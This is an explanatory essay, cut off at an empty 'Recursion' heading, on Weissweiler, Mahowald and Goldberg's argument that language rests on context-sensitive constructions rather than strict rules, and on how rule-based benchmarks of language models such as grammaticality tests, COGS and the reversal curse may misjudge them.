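# Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg's argument that linguistic generalizations are not rules

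## The paper and the two accounts of language it contrasts

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and so can assign a probability to any sentence. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that many tests of these models rest on a mistaken view of human language, in which strict symbolic rules generate every sentence and fix its meaning. They argue instead that people speak and understand by combining constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. Constructions are sensitive to context, and many are specific to particular words. A language model that fails to follow a strict rule may therefore be doing what a person would do. This is a position paper with no new experiments, and it relies on English examples and other people's studies.

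Leonie Weissweiler is a computational linguist whose doctoral thesis set out to test language models on constructions, including rare ones whose meanings are hard to derive from their words. Kyle Mahowald teaches linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that linguists have something to gain from the models. Adele Goldberg, of Princeton's psychology department, has worked on constructions since the 1990s and is one of the best-known advocates of the constructionist approach. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, she traces a lasting scepticism about symbolic formalisms to the linguist George Lakoff, who taught that strict definitions often fail even for familiar concepts.

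Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 18 February 2025 and revised it in May and September. The final text appeared on 24 September 2025 in the proceedings of *The Second International Workshop on Construction Grammars and NLP*, held in Düsseldorf. (NLP is natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language.) Weissweiler co-edited the proceedings and Goldberg gave an invited talk, so it was a friendly venue. They changed the wording between the May preprint and the September publication, and one change weakened the central claim.

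### Language as a system of rules

Linguists use the word "rule" in several senses. In the September text Weissweiler and colleagues reserve it for a strict one, which they take from the psychologist Steven Pinker. A rule in this sense is a generalization that contains variables. Any member of a general category can stand in for a variable, and it makes no difference how frequent that member is, how much it resembles known cases or what the context is. A textbook phrase structure rule is an example:

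NP → Det Adj N

A noun phrase (NP), on this rule, may consist of a determiner, an adjective and a noun, in that order. Put "a" for Det, "green" for Adj and "cube" for N, and the result is "a green cube". A second rule supplies the meaning. If "green" stands for the set of green things and "cube" for the set of cubes, the phrase stands for whatever belongs to both:

⟦green cube⟧ = ⟦green⟧ ∩ ⟦cube⟧ = {x : x is green and x is a cube}

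The two rules illustrate compositionality, the principle that the meanings of words and the syntactic rules that combine them determine the meaning of a sentence. Interpretation runs from the bottom up, and each word contributes roughly the same meaning to every phrase it appears in.

The authors also use colour words to argue that the principle does not always hold. In *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*, Goldberg (2026) contrasts red squares and red triangles, for which intersection works perfectly, with red hair, red grapefruit and red tape. Red hair is closer to orange, and bureaucratic red tape is neither red nor tape. But intersection is only the simplest compositional rule. Semanticists who believe in compositionality have other operations for phrases like "former president", which names somebody outside the set of presidents. They can probably explain red hair too, by letting the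 noun adjust the standard for "red". Red tape is harder for them to explain, and they usually treat it as an idiom that speakers memorize.

What made rules attractive was their reach. The September text has an example with nonce words, invented words that show whether a pattern extends beyond memorized cases. Anyone who learns that "blonky" is a modifier and "gravimin" a countable noun can work out that a blonky gravimin is a gravimin that is blonky. Early statistical models could not do this. A bigram model, one of the simplest, estimates the probability of a word from the single word before it:

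P(gravimin | blonky) = count("blonky gravimin") / count("blonky")

If the training text contains "blonky" but never the pair, the model gives the pair a probability of zero, the same as for a random jumble of words. Engineers later found ways to give unseen pairs a small probability, but the model still can't identify what kind of phrase a new pair is. A model that uses only the previous word also can't connect "keys" with "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are here", because the word before "are" is "cabinet". Noam Chomsky emphasized the problem of such long-distance links in 1957, and many people came to think that only rules could explain human language. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised similar doubts about neural networks.

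Current language models come from the statistical tradition and contain no hand-written grammar, yet they can handle new combinations. Weissweiler and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recognized "a blonky gravimin" as a noun phrase and proposed several meanings, including a person or act that awkwardly pretends to be serious. That reading seems to come from similar-sounding words, perhaps "wonky" and "gravity", whereas a strict rule ignores similarity. So a system can generalize without anyone writing rules into it, though the example doesn't show whether training builds something rule-like inside the network.

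As evidence that the rule picture persists, the paper cites a survey of 79 NLP researchers in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024). Weissweiler and colleagues report that 87% of the respondents thought language models insufficiently compositional, and 39% thought explicit symbolic rules necessary. The 87% figure is weaker support than it looks. The survey's companion page, *Toward Compositional Behavior*, defines compositional behaviour by outputs alone: a model that handles the parts of an input correctly, in isolation or in other combinations, will also handle the whole correctly. A researcher can think that models fall short of this without thinking that rules generate language. At least 48% of the respondents (87 minus 39) found the models insufficiently compositional but did not endorse explicit rules. The answers also concern the models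 of 2024.

### Language as a network of constructions

Weissweiler and colleagues define a construction as a form that speakers have learned to link with a function, or more often with several related ones. The definition is deliberately broad, covering the word "nevertheless", the idiom "jump the shark", the partly filled pattern "give <someone> a call" and the fully abstract double-object construction, as in "She gave him a book". Many constructions have slots, or open positions. A slot is like a variable in a rule, but it restricts what can fill it and shapes how people understand the filler.

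In the May preprint Weissweiler and colleagues put seven differences between rules and constructions into a table. The September text covers much the same ground in prose. Here they are with an example each:

| | Rules | Constructions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Common, abstract patterns | Words, idioms, and patterns both common and rare | "jump the shark" |
| Function | Abstract only | Anything from specific content to social attitude | "It's nice of you to be here" |
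| Ingredients | Variables only | Slots, fixed words or both | "He charmed his way into the meeting" |
| Context and number | Context-free and few | Context-sensitive and very many | "a red book", perhaps one about communism |
| Organization | Unstructured list | Connected network | "throw someone a bone" beside "throw someone a ball" |
| Frequency and similarity | No influence | Constant influence | "hazard a guess" |
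| Open positions | Any word of the right grammatical category | Restrictions of many kinds | "quicker", but hardly "benter" |

Coverage, function and ingredients are connected because all of them remove the division between the dictionary and the grammar. On the rule account, the dictionary holds what is idiosyncratic and the grammar holds what is general. "He charmed his way into the meeting" is both, since a wide range of verbs can replace "charmed" but the noun has to be "way". The pattern also has a meaning of its own, since the sentence means that he got in even though "charm" is not a verb of motion. In a pair of examples from Goldberg's slides, "Joe married his way into the family" makes Joe sound like a schemer, while "Joe married into the family" does not. A pattern can convey meaning even with an invented verb. Most people will guess from "She mooped him something" that he received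 something. Goldberg's explanation for such meanings is that "give" accounts for about half of all uses of this double-object construction, so the pattern takes on the meaning of giving and keeps it with other verbs. That is why "She baked him something" implies that she meant him to have it.

The contrasts about frequency, context and organization concern what speakers remember. Goldberg found "hazard a guess" only 187 times in a billion-word corpus of American English, but when "hazard" occurs there as a verb, "a guess" follows it 49% of the time. When 20 adults were asked to continue "I can't try to hazard", about half supplied "a guess". This knowledge is item-specific, meaning that it concerns particular words and can't be predicted from the general pattern of verb plus object. People also hazard wild guesses and educated ones, so the phrase is not frozen. A network can hold both the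 familiar phrase and the general pattern, with links between them. The authors think this network is large, with a speaker mastering hundreds of thousands of constructions, whereas a rule theorist would hope to need only a short list of rules and a dictionary.

Slots in a construction play the role that variables play in a rule. The word "ago" calls for a stretch of time before it, as in "three years ago". In "three rest stops ago", the filler names places on a motorway, and the listener reinterprets it as the time since the car passed them. Linguists call this reinterpretation of a word or phrase to fit its construction coercion. Other slots are more restrictive. One can say "It's big of you to reach the top shelf", with a touch of sarcasm, but Goldberg marks "It's tall of you to reach the top shelf" and "It was good of the dishwasher to save water" as odd. Speakers use this pattern to judge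 someone's conduct, so it needs an adjective that can express praise or blame and an agent who can deserve it. Many of these restrictions are matters of degree. "She told them something" is fine and "She proclaimed them something" is worse, though perhaps not impossible. A judgment that a sentence is more or less acceptable, rather than simply right or wrong, is called a gradient judgment.

### "X is the new Y"

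The paper's longest example is the pattern "X is the new Y", which most English speakers know from "Orange is the new black" and "50 is the new 40". The pattern is productive, meaning that people keep making new instances, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil". A rule that put a noun phrase in each of X and Y would be easy to write, but it would also produce unwanted sentences such as "Orange is the new oil".

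According to Weissweiler and colleagues, a speaker who says "X is the new Y" must be presenting X, a little playfully, as having the place in the culture that Y used to have. "Chips are the new oil" works because economies depend on chips and governments compete for them, as they did with oil. "Orange is the new oil" fails because neither the colour nor the fruit has taken over anything that oil once did. Requiring X and Y to be the same kind of thing would exclude the orange sentence, but it would allow "103 is the new 101", which has two numbers just as "50 is the new 40" does. Ages carry expectations about how people live, and a fifty-year-old can now be living as forty-year-olds once did. The numbers 101 and 103 carry no comparable expectations. In the preprint, Weissweiler and colleagues wrote that "103 is the new 101" makes little sense. In the September text, they wrote more mildly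 that it would need an unusual context.

A defender of rules can build on that small revision. If the right context can make a sentence acceptable (a boom in orange-juice futures, say, for "Orange is the new oil"), then perhaps the grammar generates all of these sentences and our knowledge of the world filters out the silly ones. Constructionists reply that the filter is specific to this pattern. A learner can't work out from oranges, oil or the word "new" that the sentence compares cultural roles, and has to learn this along with the form. I think the reply succeeds for this example, though it doesn't show that the rest of the grammar works the same way.

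Lastly, the authors suggest that formal logic would probably give "Black is the old orange" the same translation as "Orange is the new black", although English speakers do not use one to mean the other. A plausible translation of both is that there is some role that black used to fill and orange fills now. This makes the two sentences true in exactly the same circumstances, so the authors are right on this point, but it loses the direction of the comparison. In the familiar sentence, black is the known standard and orange is the news, while in the reversed sentence orange is the standard. The loss counts against a logic that records only when sentences are true, but less against formal theories that also represent what a speaker takes for granted.

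### "Explain me this" and statistical preemption

These slots readily accept new fillers, which leaves the question of why speakers reject some combinations they understand perfectly well. In *Explain me this*, Goldberg observes that native English speakers find "She tweeted them the story" unremarkable but stubbornly reject "She explained him the story". A rule that gives two objects to any verb of telling would allow both. The authors say such a rule overgenerates, and the September text lists "Explain them the problem" among the odd sentences that rules predict.

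Goldberg's answer is statistical preemption, in which people learn to avoid a possible wording because speakers regularly use a competing one where it would have fitted. Suppose a child hears "She explained the story to him" when the speaker could have conveyed nearly the same message with "She explained him the story". After many such occasions, the child treats "explain" with "to" as the convention and the alternative as wrong, without anyone correcting a mistake. "Tweet" was too recent to have such a history, and "tell" and "email" offered close models that encouraged people to extend the pattern. Goldberg calls this second influence coverage, roughly the extent to which earlier examples already span the new use.

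Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, apply the idea to adjectives like "afraid", which sound wrong in "the afraid boy". Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, apply it to verbs in phrases like "disappear a rabbit". A rule theorist can mark "explain" as an exception in the dictionary, but that leaves open how a learner discovers the exception. It seems hard to account for this without some sensitivity to frequency and to competing wordings.

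### Rules as a limiting case

The paper's title is more sweeping than its text. Weissweiler and colleagues say they do not deny the existence of categorical rules in every language. Where a language needs one, they would treat it as a limiting case, a construction so abstract that its slots accept any member of a category. They mention the linguist Ray Jackendoff's symbolic rule for English verbs with particles, which covers the form of "look up" and "look down". Speakers still have to learn the meanings one by one, since they can look up a number or look down on someone, but not look down a number.

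The May preprint already contained the limiting case, but Weissweiler and colleagues wrote flatly in its abstract that natural languages "are not based on rules". In September they changed this to "not based on neatly separable, compositional rules" and added that several current linguistic theories build frequency or function into their rules and so fall outside the criticism. Their publication record still has the older abstract, with the stronger claim.

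Given the concession, the title means that strict rules are a special case, rather than that no linguistic generalization is a rule. Most of what speakers know, on this view, is more particular, more graded and more dependent on context. This is a claim about proportions, but the authors do not try to measure them. A few highly abstract constructions could turn out to take part in nearly every sentence, and strict rules would then account for much of how sentences are built. The authors' account of how constructions combine raises the same issue. One construction, which may itself contain others, fills a slot in another. Repeating this step can build sentences of any length, as phrase structure rules do, and the difference between the two accounts then depends on how much the slots restrict what can fill them.

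## Why the authors think rule-based tests misjudge language models

If strict rules are only a limiting case of what speakers know, a test of whether models follow them can count a humanlike answer as wrong. Weissweiler and colleagues think this has happened often. By their count, tests that presume rules made up more than half of GLUE, a 2018 benchmark of general language ability. Early models did poorly on such tests, and many researchers concluded that the models only imitated surface patterns.

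A low score can mislead because the method may fail to elicit a model's linguistic ability, or because the answer key may count as correct something that people don't do. The authors' thesis is about the answer key, but their best evidence concerns the method. That evidence comes from a dispute over grammaticality in which Mahowald took part.

### Yes-or-no grammaticality

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight phenomena, including nested clauses and adjective order. Each model judged each sentence ten times between November 2022 and February 2023, for a total of 2,400 answers. Eighty native speakers answered the same question, each for a single phenomenon.

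The researchers openly based their design on a rule-based view of language. They wrote that someone who has learned a rule applies it wherever it is productive and reliably notices violations. A model with humanlike knowledge should therefore answer correctly and give the same answer every time. They expected it to be at least as consistent as a person, since software doesn't get tired or distracted.

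| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 (GPT-3) | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 (GPT-3) | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures in the first two, using the fact that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were equally common. All three models accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, but the gap was only 11 to 18 percentage points, and a strong tendency to say yes nearly hid it. The models were also inconsistent. Of ten answers to the same sentence, an average of 1.84 went against the model's own majority, out of a maximum of five. People did far better on the ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded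 that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, came to the opposite conclusion by measuring probabilities instead of asking questions. Their measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word after the words before it:

S(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

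The less expected a word is, the higher its surprisal, and a sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals. The researchers compared minimal pairs, which are sentences that match except at the point being tested. For example, one of the original ungrammatical items, about a stolen trophy and the athlete who had won it, leaves out the verb "won". Adding the verb makes the sentence grammatical, and a model passes if this version has the lower total surprisal. The models scored at or near the maximum on this measure, and Weissweiler and colleagues report a strong positive correlation with the human judgments that Dentella's team had collected.

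A model can prefer the right sentence and still give the wrong answer about it, because answering also requires connecting the word "grammatical" with its knowledge of the grammar. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that explicit questions are unreliable for this reason and may understate models' knowledge of syntax. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, makes the same point about children, noting that a five-year-old can talk very well without being able to say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Lupyan, who worked on the Hu study, adds that base models, which are trained only to predict text, show grammaticality in their surprisal but seem unable to judge it when asked. In preliminary tests, models became able to explicitly separate grammar from meaning after a little further training on instructions, none of which involved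 grammaticality. A lack of such training can't fully explain the poor results of the three models in the original experiment, because OpenAI had already given all of them further training of that general kind.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one, and that fewer than half of the sentences in Hu et al.'s study came from their own. They also argued that if surprisal tracks grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, similar to the models' accuracy when asked directly.

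The threshold result proves less than it seems to, because total surprisal rises with the length of a sentence and the rarity of its words. One of the grammatical test items is a 26-word sentence about a grad student and an ancient manuscript, and almost any model will give it a higher total than the four-word jumble "Apple ate I an". A perfect speaker of English would also appear to fail if we could see only the total probabilities they assigned to sentences. Minimal pairs are designed to cancel out these differences, so the models' success on them is evidence of sensitivity to grammar.

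The reply is stronger on fairness. The human participants saw one sentence at a time, without a better version to compare it with. Hu's team also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for explicit judgments and found that they outperformed people, a result Lupyan still cites for GPT-4. But Leivada and colleagues found that at least one response in those data was scored very generously. The models had to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, and the researchers had accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a right answer. One such response does not overturn the result, but it makes the comparison with people less reliable.

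Minimal pairs keep the same correct answers as the older tests, because someone still has to decide in advance that one sentence is good and the other bad. The Hu study therefore shows that models pass a rule-based test once the method improves, but it doesn't show that those answers were wrong.

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg cite other researchers' studies as evidence against scoring models with yes-or-no labels. Tom Juzek (2024) collected human ratings for part of CoLA, a widely used set of sentences from linguistics textbooks with such labels, and found that people judged even these sentences by degrees. Ewa Dąbrowska (2010) found that in sentences with long-distance grammatical links, the choice of words affected ordinary speakers' judgments more than linguists'. Binary labels hide both effects, whether or not the underlying grammar is categorical.

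Dependency parsing, another common test of syntax, has a related problem. Annotators link the words of a sentence in pairs and must name one word in each pair as the head. In the September text, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg point to patterns that have no obvious head, such as "the Xer, the Yer" (as in "the bigger, the better"), and to others that seem to have two. A parser can lose points on these patterns for choosing a different head from the one set by the annotators' convention.

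### Contradictions that listeners forgive

Natural language inference tests whether a model can tell if one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). When Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced a large collection of such sentence pairs in 2015, they called entailment and contradiction "central to all aspects of natural language meaning". Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg object to the word "all", because both notions come from formal logic, which treats "and" and "but" as equivalent and has no natural way to represent a question or a command.

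They also doubt that listeners look for contradictions. Taken word by word, "The boy is depressed but he is not DEPRESSED" contradicts itself, but a listener will more likely understand that the boy is somewhat low but not severely so. The May preprint used the example "The boy is depressed; The boy is not depressed", without capitals for emphasis, and the authors suggested that a listener might suppose that clinicians disagreed.

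They explain this with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice: listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant and helpful, and interpret the words accordingly. But this explanation also depends on recognizing contradiction. The listener looks for a second sense of "depressed" because the plain reading can't be true, and a model that couldn't recognize contradictions would have no reason to look. The example is a good argument against forcing one label on a pair of sentences without context, but not against testing whether models can recognize a contradiction.

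The authors' attack on a rule about comparatives is weaker. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) tested whether models had learned that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X, whatever X, Y and Z mean. (Both versions of the paper misprint the ending as "Z is less Y than Z", which nothing could satisfy.) From "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" it should follow that Bob is less cheerful than Anne. Write d(cheerful, Anne) for the degree to which Anne is cheerful, and the two sentences come out as one inequality read from either end:

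d(cheerful, Anne) > d(cheerful, Bob)

d(cheerful, Bob) < d(cheerful, Anne)

Weissweiler and colleagues reply that the content of X, Y and Z matters. Nobody would conclude from "Anne is more cheerful than careful" that careful is less cheerful than Anne. A defender of the rule has an easy answer, which is that X and Z stand for individuals and "careful" isn't one. The sentence about Anne compares two qualities of a single person:

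d(cheerful, Anne) > d(careful, Anne)

This can also be reversed, and the result, "Anne is less careful than cheerful", does follow. The objection is right only that the string "more … than" doesn't show which comparison a speaker is making, so a learner has to know both patterns. A constructionist can call them two constructions. But within each pattern, the inference seems to hold for any name and any adjective that allows degrees, which is about as close to a strict rule as English gets.

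Their other example is "Anne is higher than Bob and Bob is higher than Anne". The authors say listeners would infer that Bob climbed past Anne during the first half of the sentence, or that Bob has been smoking something. That is surely right, but it supports the other side, because both readings avoid breaking the rule by changing the time or the sense of "high". A model that could not infer from "Anne is higher than Bob" that Bob is not higher than Anne would be missing something that people know.

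### New combinations of familiar parts

Tests of compositional generalization ask whether a model can interpret new combinations of parts it has already learned. In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, a model has to translate sentences into logical formulas. Suppose it has learned from "the girl", "the hedgehog", "The cat loves the girl" and similar examples. It should then manage "The girl loves the hedgehog", which in a simplified notation becomes:

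∃e [love(e) ∧ agent(e, the girl) ∧ theme(e, the hedgehog)]

The formula means that there is an event of loving, in which the girl does the loving and the hedgehog is its object. Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch on this one task. The networks got 96% to 99% of formulas right for new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, but only 16% to 35% for sentences that needed new combinations. These results are from 2020 and are weak evidence about today's models.

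The authors have two complaints about COGS. The first is that a word's meaning shifts with the words around it, so "love" means something different in "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes". The second is that a model that has met "Jane gave the cake to John" should not automatically extend the pattern to "Jane gave John the cake", because the two forms present the information differently and verbs differ in how often they appear in each. Both observations are true, but neither explains the errors. The formula a COGS model has to produce records who loves whom, which is equally clear in both mosquito sentences. The choice between the two forms of "give" matters to a speaker, but a COGS model, like a listener, is given the sentence and only has to interpret it. Goldberg's own work on "She explained him the story" concerns sentences that people reject but understand perfectly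 well.

The authors seem to have reconsidered this point. In the May preprint they suggested that models' failures to produce such formulas "may be consistent with human interpretation". In the September text they say only that concentrating on tasks like COGS may distort our view of how models handle natural language, a milder claim that is much easier to defend.

A better objection to COGS has nothing to do with constructions. Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts showed in *ReCOGS* (2023) that the worst failures came from incidental features of the formulas. For example, COGS numbers its variables by the position of words in the sentence, so a model can understand who did what and still write the wrong number. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the formulas in an equivalent notation and removed demands unrelated to meaning, even simple models made some progress, though the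 revised test remained hard. So the low scores did understate what the networks could do, but the notation was the cause. Wu and colleagues still thought compositional generalization was well worth testing.

Weissweiler and colleagues also criticize, more broadly, the practice of translating sentences into formal notation. Abstract Meaning Representation, a widely used scheme, gives "he described her as a genius" and "his description of her: genius" the same analysis. The first is about her intellect, but the second can also be read as praise for his cleverly tactful description. A model scored against this notation would get no credit for noticing the difference.

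The second compositional test they discuss comes from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018), who wrote that a person who learns a new verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. A network might learn "jump" by itself and "walk twice" as a phrase, then have to carry out "jump twice". The networks failed almost completely.

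The authors grant that the rule works for this small world of commands, but they deny that it extends to English. "Think twice" means to hesitate, and "going twice" suggests an auction. Activities with no natural end are hard to count, so "work twice" usually continues as "work twice as hard". Even a phrase with an invented word can have a richer meaning. The authors suggest that if "flam" means any kind of event, people will probably take a "green flam" to be an eco-friendly event or one for beginners.

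These examples show that a model needs to know more than the rule, but not that it can do without the rule. Anyone who knows what "blink" means can follow the command "blink twice", and knowing the idiom "think twice" does not interfere. The networks' failure was real, but it would have been a mistake to treat success on such commands as a measure of general skill in English.

### The reversal curse

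The authors extend their argument to what looks like a failure of basic logic. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found, in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, that a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was. It gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Berglund's team called this the reversal curse.

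Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that language models don't treat "is" as symmetrical because they learn from ordinary language, where sentences seldom mean the same thing in reverse. People say "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" to urge others to take mental illness seriously, but "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness" makes a different point. Similarly, "night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests relentless activity.

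This explanation doesn't fit the Scholz example well. The two orders may differ in emphasis, but anyone who remembers the fact can use it in both directions. Berglund and colleagues also point out that "B is A" is more likely to occur where the training text contains "A is B", so the text contains evidence for reversal. A simpler explanation is that learning to predict each next word in that one sentence gives a model practice in going from the name to the office, but not from the office to the name.

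A later result cited in the September text fits this simpler explanation. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) put the facts from Berglund's dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and it answered the reversed questions with 100% accuracy. The authors cite this as a sign that models, like people, can now generalize by rule when a task requires it. But the result also counts against their account of the curse. Gemini had learned from the same asymmetrical language as other models, yet it could reverse sentences given in its prompt, so the weakness seems to lie in how models store and retrieve what they learn in training.

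### What better tests would look like

The recommendations in the September text are more convincing than some of the examples that lead to them. The authors want test sentences taken from real texts and checked by people for naturalness, rather than generated by a program that fills templates with interchangeable words. Multi-NLI is a poor example of a template-based test, because the first sentence in each pair comes from real speech or writing and a crowdworker wrote the second. The authors also want researchers to vary the context systematically, collect graded human judgments, and gather evidence of how people interpret a sentence as well as how acceptable they find it.

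Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg also warn that instructions can shape the answers. People who are told that "red X" means an X that is red, whatever X is, will answer accordingly, even though they know that red hair is closer to orange. The choice of items can reveal the expected answers too. If some pairs match and others set "The cup is green" against "The cup is blue", participants soon work out which ones the experimenter regards as contradictions, although a cup can be green on one side and blue on the other. They argue that researchers should vary the participants and their dialects as readily as they vary the models.

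The authors think simple rule-based tests can still be useful for languages with little digital text and for models of limited capacity. This exception is sensible and softens their criticism of the older benchmarks, since the networks first tested on COGS had limited capacity.

The test they praise most is NOPE, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2021), which concerns presuppositions, the things a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "She stopped smoking", for instance, takes for granted that she used to smoke. Parrish's team chose ten constructions that carry presuppositions and gathered at least 100 naturally occurring examples of each, with the two preceding sentences for context. Human raters gave graded judgments of how far each inference held, and could use what they knew about the world. The team compared several models with the raters. The models did well in simple cases but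 missed most of the exceptions, where the context had led people to a different judgment. This failure can't be explained by saying the models were tested against a rule that people don't follow, because the correct answers came from people's own judgments in context.

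## The case for rules, and proposals to reconcile the two accounts

Scoring models against people rather than rules makes a difference only if people depart from the rules, and many linguists and philosophers think that rules are central to what people know. They did not write their best arguments in reply to Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg. Some of those arguments are decades older than the paper, and several recent ones are replies to Futrell and Mahowald, whose article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026 with commentaries from other researchers. Mahowald is an author of both works, and objections to one often bear on the other.

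### Systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody who speaks English understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Speakers of a language who can understand or say one sentence can also understand or say related ones, a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. A tourist who relies on a phrase book may lack it, and be able to ask where the station is but unable to say anything else about stations.

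They explained it by supposing that the mind represents a sentence as a structure with parts. The same three symbols occur in both sentences about John and Mary, in different positions:

loves(John, Mary)

loves(Mary, John)

A mind that builds one of these sentences from the general pattern loves(x, y) can also build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn then posed a dilemma for anyone who proposed neural networks as models of the mind. If a network lacks such structure, its designers can train it on both sentences, but they could just as easily train it on only one, so systematicity would be an accident. If the network has the structure, it is just a new way of building a symbol system.

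A constructionist can explain the same fact with slots. The English transitive construction has one slot for whoever loves and another for whoever is loved, and John and Mary can each fill either one. Weissweiler and colleagues observe that mosquitoes and girls "love" in different ways, but this does little to weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because they required only that a word contribute approximately the same meaning each time. As Weissweiler and colleagues note, Fodor and Pylyshyn even conceded that "It's uncertain exactly how compositional natural languages actually are".

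Systematicity is good evidence that speakers represent who does what to whom separately from the particular people involved. It isn't evidence for strict rules, because a slot can represent a role in this way and still be sensitive to frequency and similarity. But a slot that accepts John, Mary and almost any other noun phrase is very close to a variable, so the two accounts are nearly the same for this part of the grammar.

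Some defenders of rules argue instead that because people mostly agree about what a new sentence means, they must all be using the same rules to interpret it. In the preprint, Weissweiler and colleagues reply that people also agree about what somebody is pointing at, and they do that from context. Context also helps people interpret sentences. If I say "the Persian cat is on the rug" to help you find the animal, I'm not claiming that it's a purebred, and it may be lying partly on the floor. This shows that agreement doesn't prove that rules exist. But the comparison with pointing is limited, because two strangers can agree about a sentence that describes something neither of them has ever seen, when their surroundings help them much less.

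### Graded judgments and categorical grammars

Constructionists rely heavily on graded judgments. This is risky because people can give graded ratings even when the category itself has no degrees. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed this in 1983 by asking people to rate how good various numbers were as examples of odd numbers. People rated 3 as a better example than 447, though they would agree that every whole number is either odd or not.

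Jon Sprouse argued for the same separation in syntax in 2007. Acceptability, on this view, is what people report when they read a sentence, and it varies continuously. Grammaticality is a property that the grammar assigns, and it can still have only two values. A simple version of the idea looks like this:

A(s) = a·G(s) + b·P(s) − c·M(s) + noise

If a sentence's rating depends on whether the grammar generates it, how plausible it is and how much it burdens memory, with each factor given some weight, ratings will spread across the whole scale even though the grammar either generates a sentence or doesn't.

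The dispute over surprisal thresholds depended on the same distinction. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the jumble "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired".

So gradedness alone can't refute a categorical grammar. Constructionists have a better case in "She explained him the story", which speakers reject even though it is short, plausible and easy to understand. Neither P nor M can explain the rejection, so a rule theorist has to attribute it to G. If children learn the exception through statistical preemption, the result could still be a yes-or-no entry in the mental dictionary. But learning it that way would require a sensitivity to frequency that a strict rule lacks, and this is stronger evidence for constructions than intermediate ratings are.

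### Idioms and literal meanings

Futrell and Mahowald describe "green tea" as partly composed and partly memorized, and they take such phrases to show that compositionality is a matter of degree. In a commentary called *What ever happened to meaning?*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply that the phrase has two readings, a literal one that covers any tea that is green and a learned one that names a drink. "Kick the bucket" also has a literal and a learned reading, but they are further apart than those of "green tea". Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that this distance comes in degrees, while the operation that produces the literal reading does not. They add that people say "that's so true", but this has not persuaded philosophers that truth is gradable.

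Goodale and Mascarenhas also defend the division of labour in formal semantics, the mathematical study of how meanings combine. A semanticist can use a placeholder for the concept of a lion and study how it combines with other meanings, while psychologists work out what concepts are. On this view, much of what Weissweiler and colleagues say about red hair and red grapefruit is about the concepts that the placeholders stand for. Goodale and Mascarenhas also see no point in asking what proportion of expressions have idiomatic readings, since the number of possible expressions is infinite. This objection is awkward for Weissweiler and colleagues because they already allow strict rules as a limiting case, and their remaining disagreement is largely about proportions. They could reply that the proportion should be measured among the expressions people actually use.

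The two-readings answer works well for phrases that speakers have stored, but less well for "Semiconductor chips are the new oil". Most people understand that sentence the first time they hear it, so they can't be retrieving a memorized meaning for all of it, and the words alone don't convey the comparison of cultural roles. A formal semanticist could write a special rule for "X is the new Y" that adds the comparison. That rule would pair a form containing particular words with a particular function, and Goldberg would call it a construction.

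In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) compare formal semantics with Mendel's laws of inheritance, which remained valuable after biologists discovered DNA but were no longer the whole study of heredity. They add that if formal semantic structure is at the core of linguistic competence, researchers should be able to recover it from any system with that competence. This is too demanding, because a model might reach the same interpretations another way, a possibility they accept elsewhere in the response.

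### Recursion

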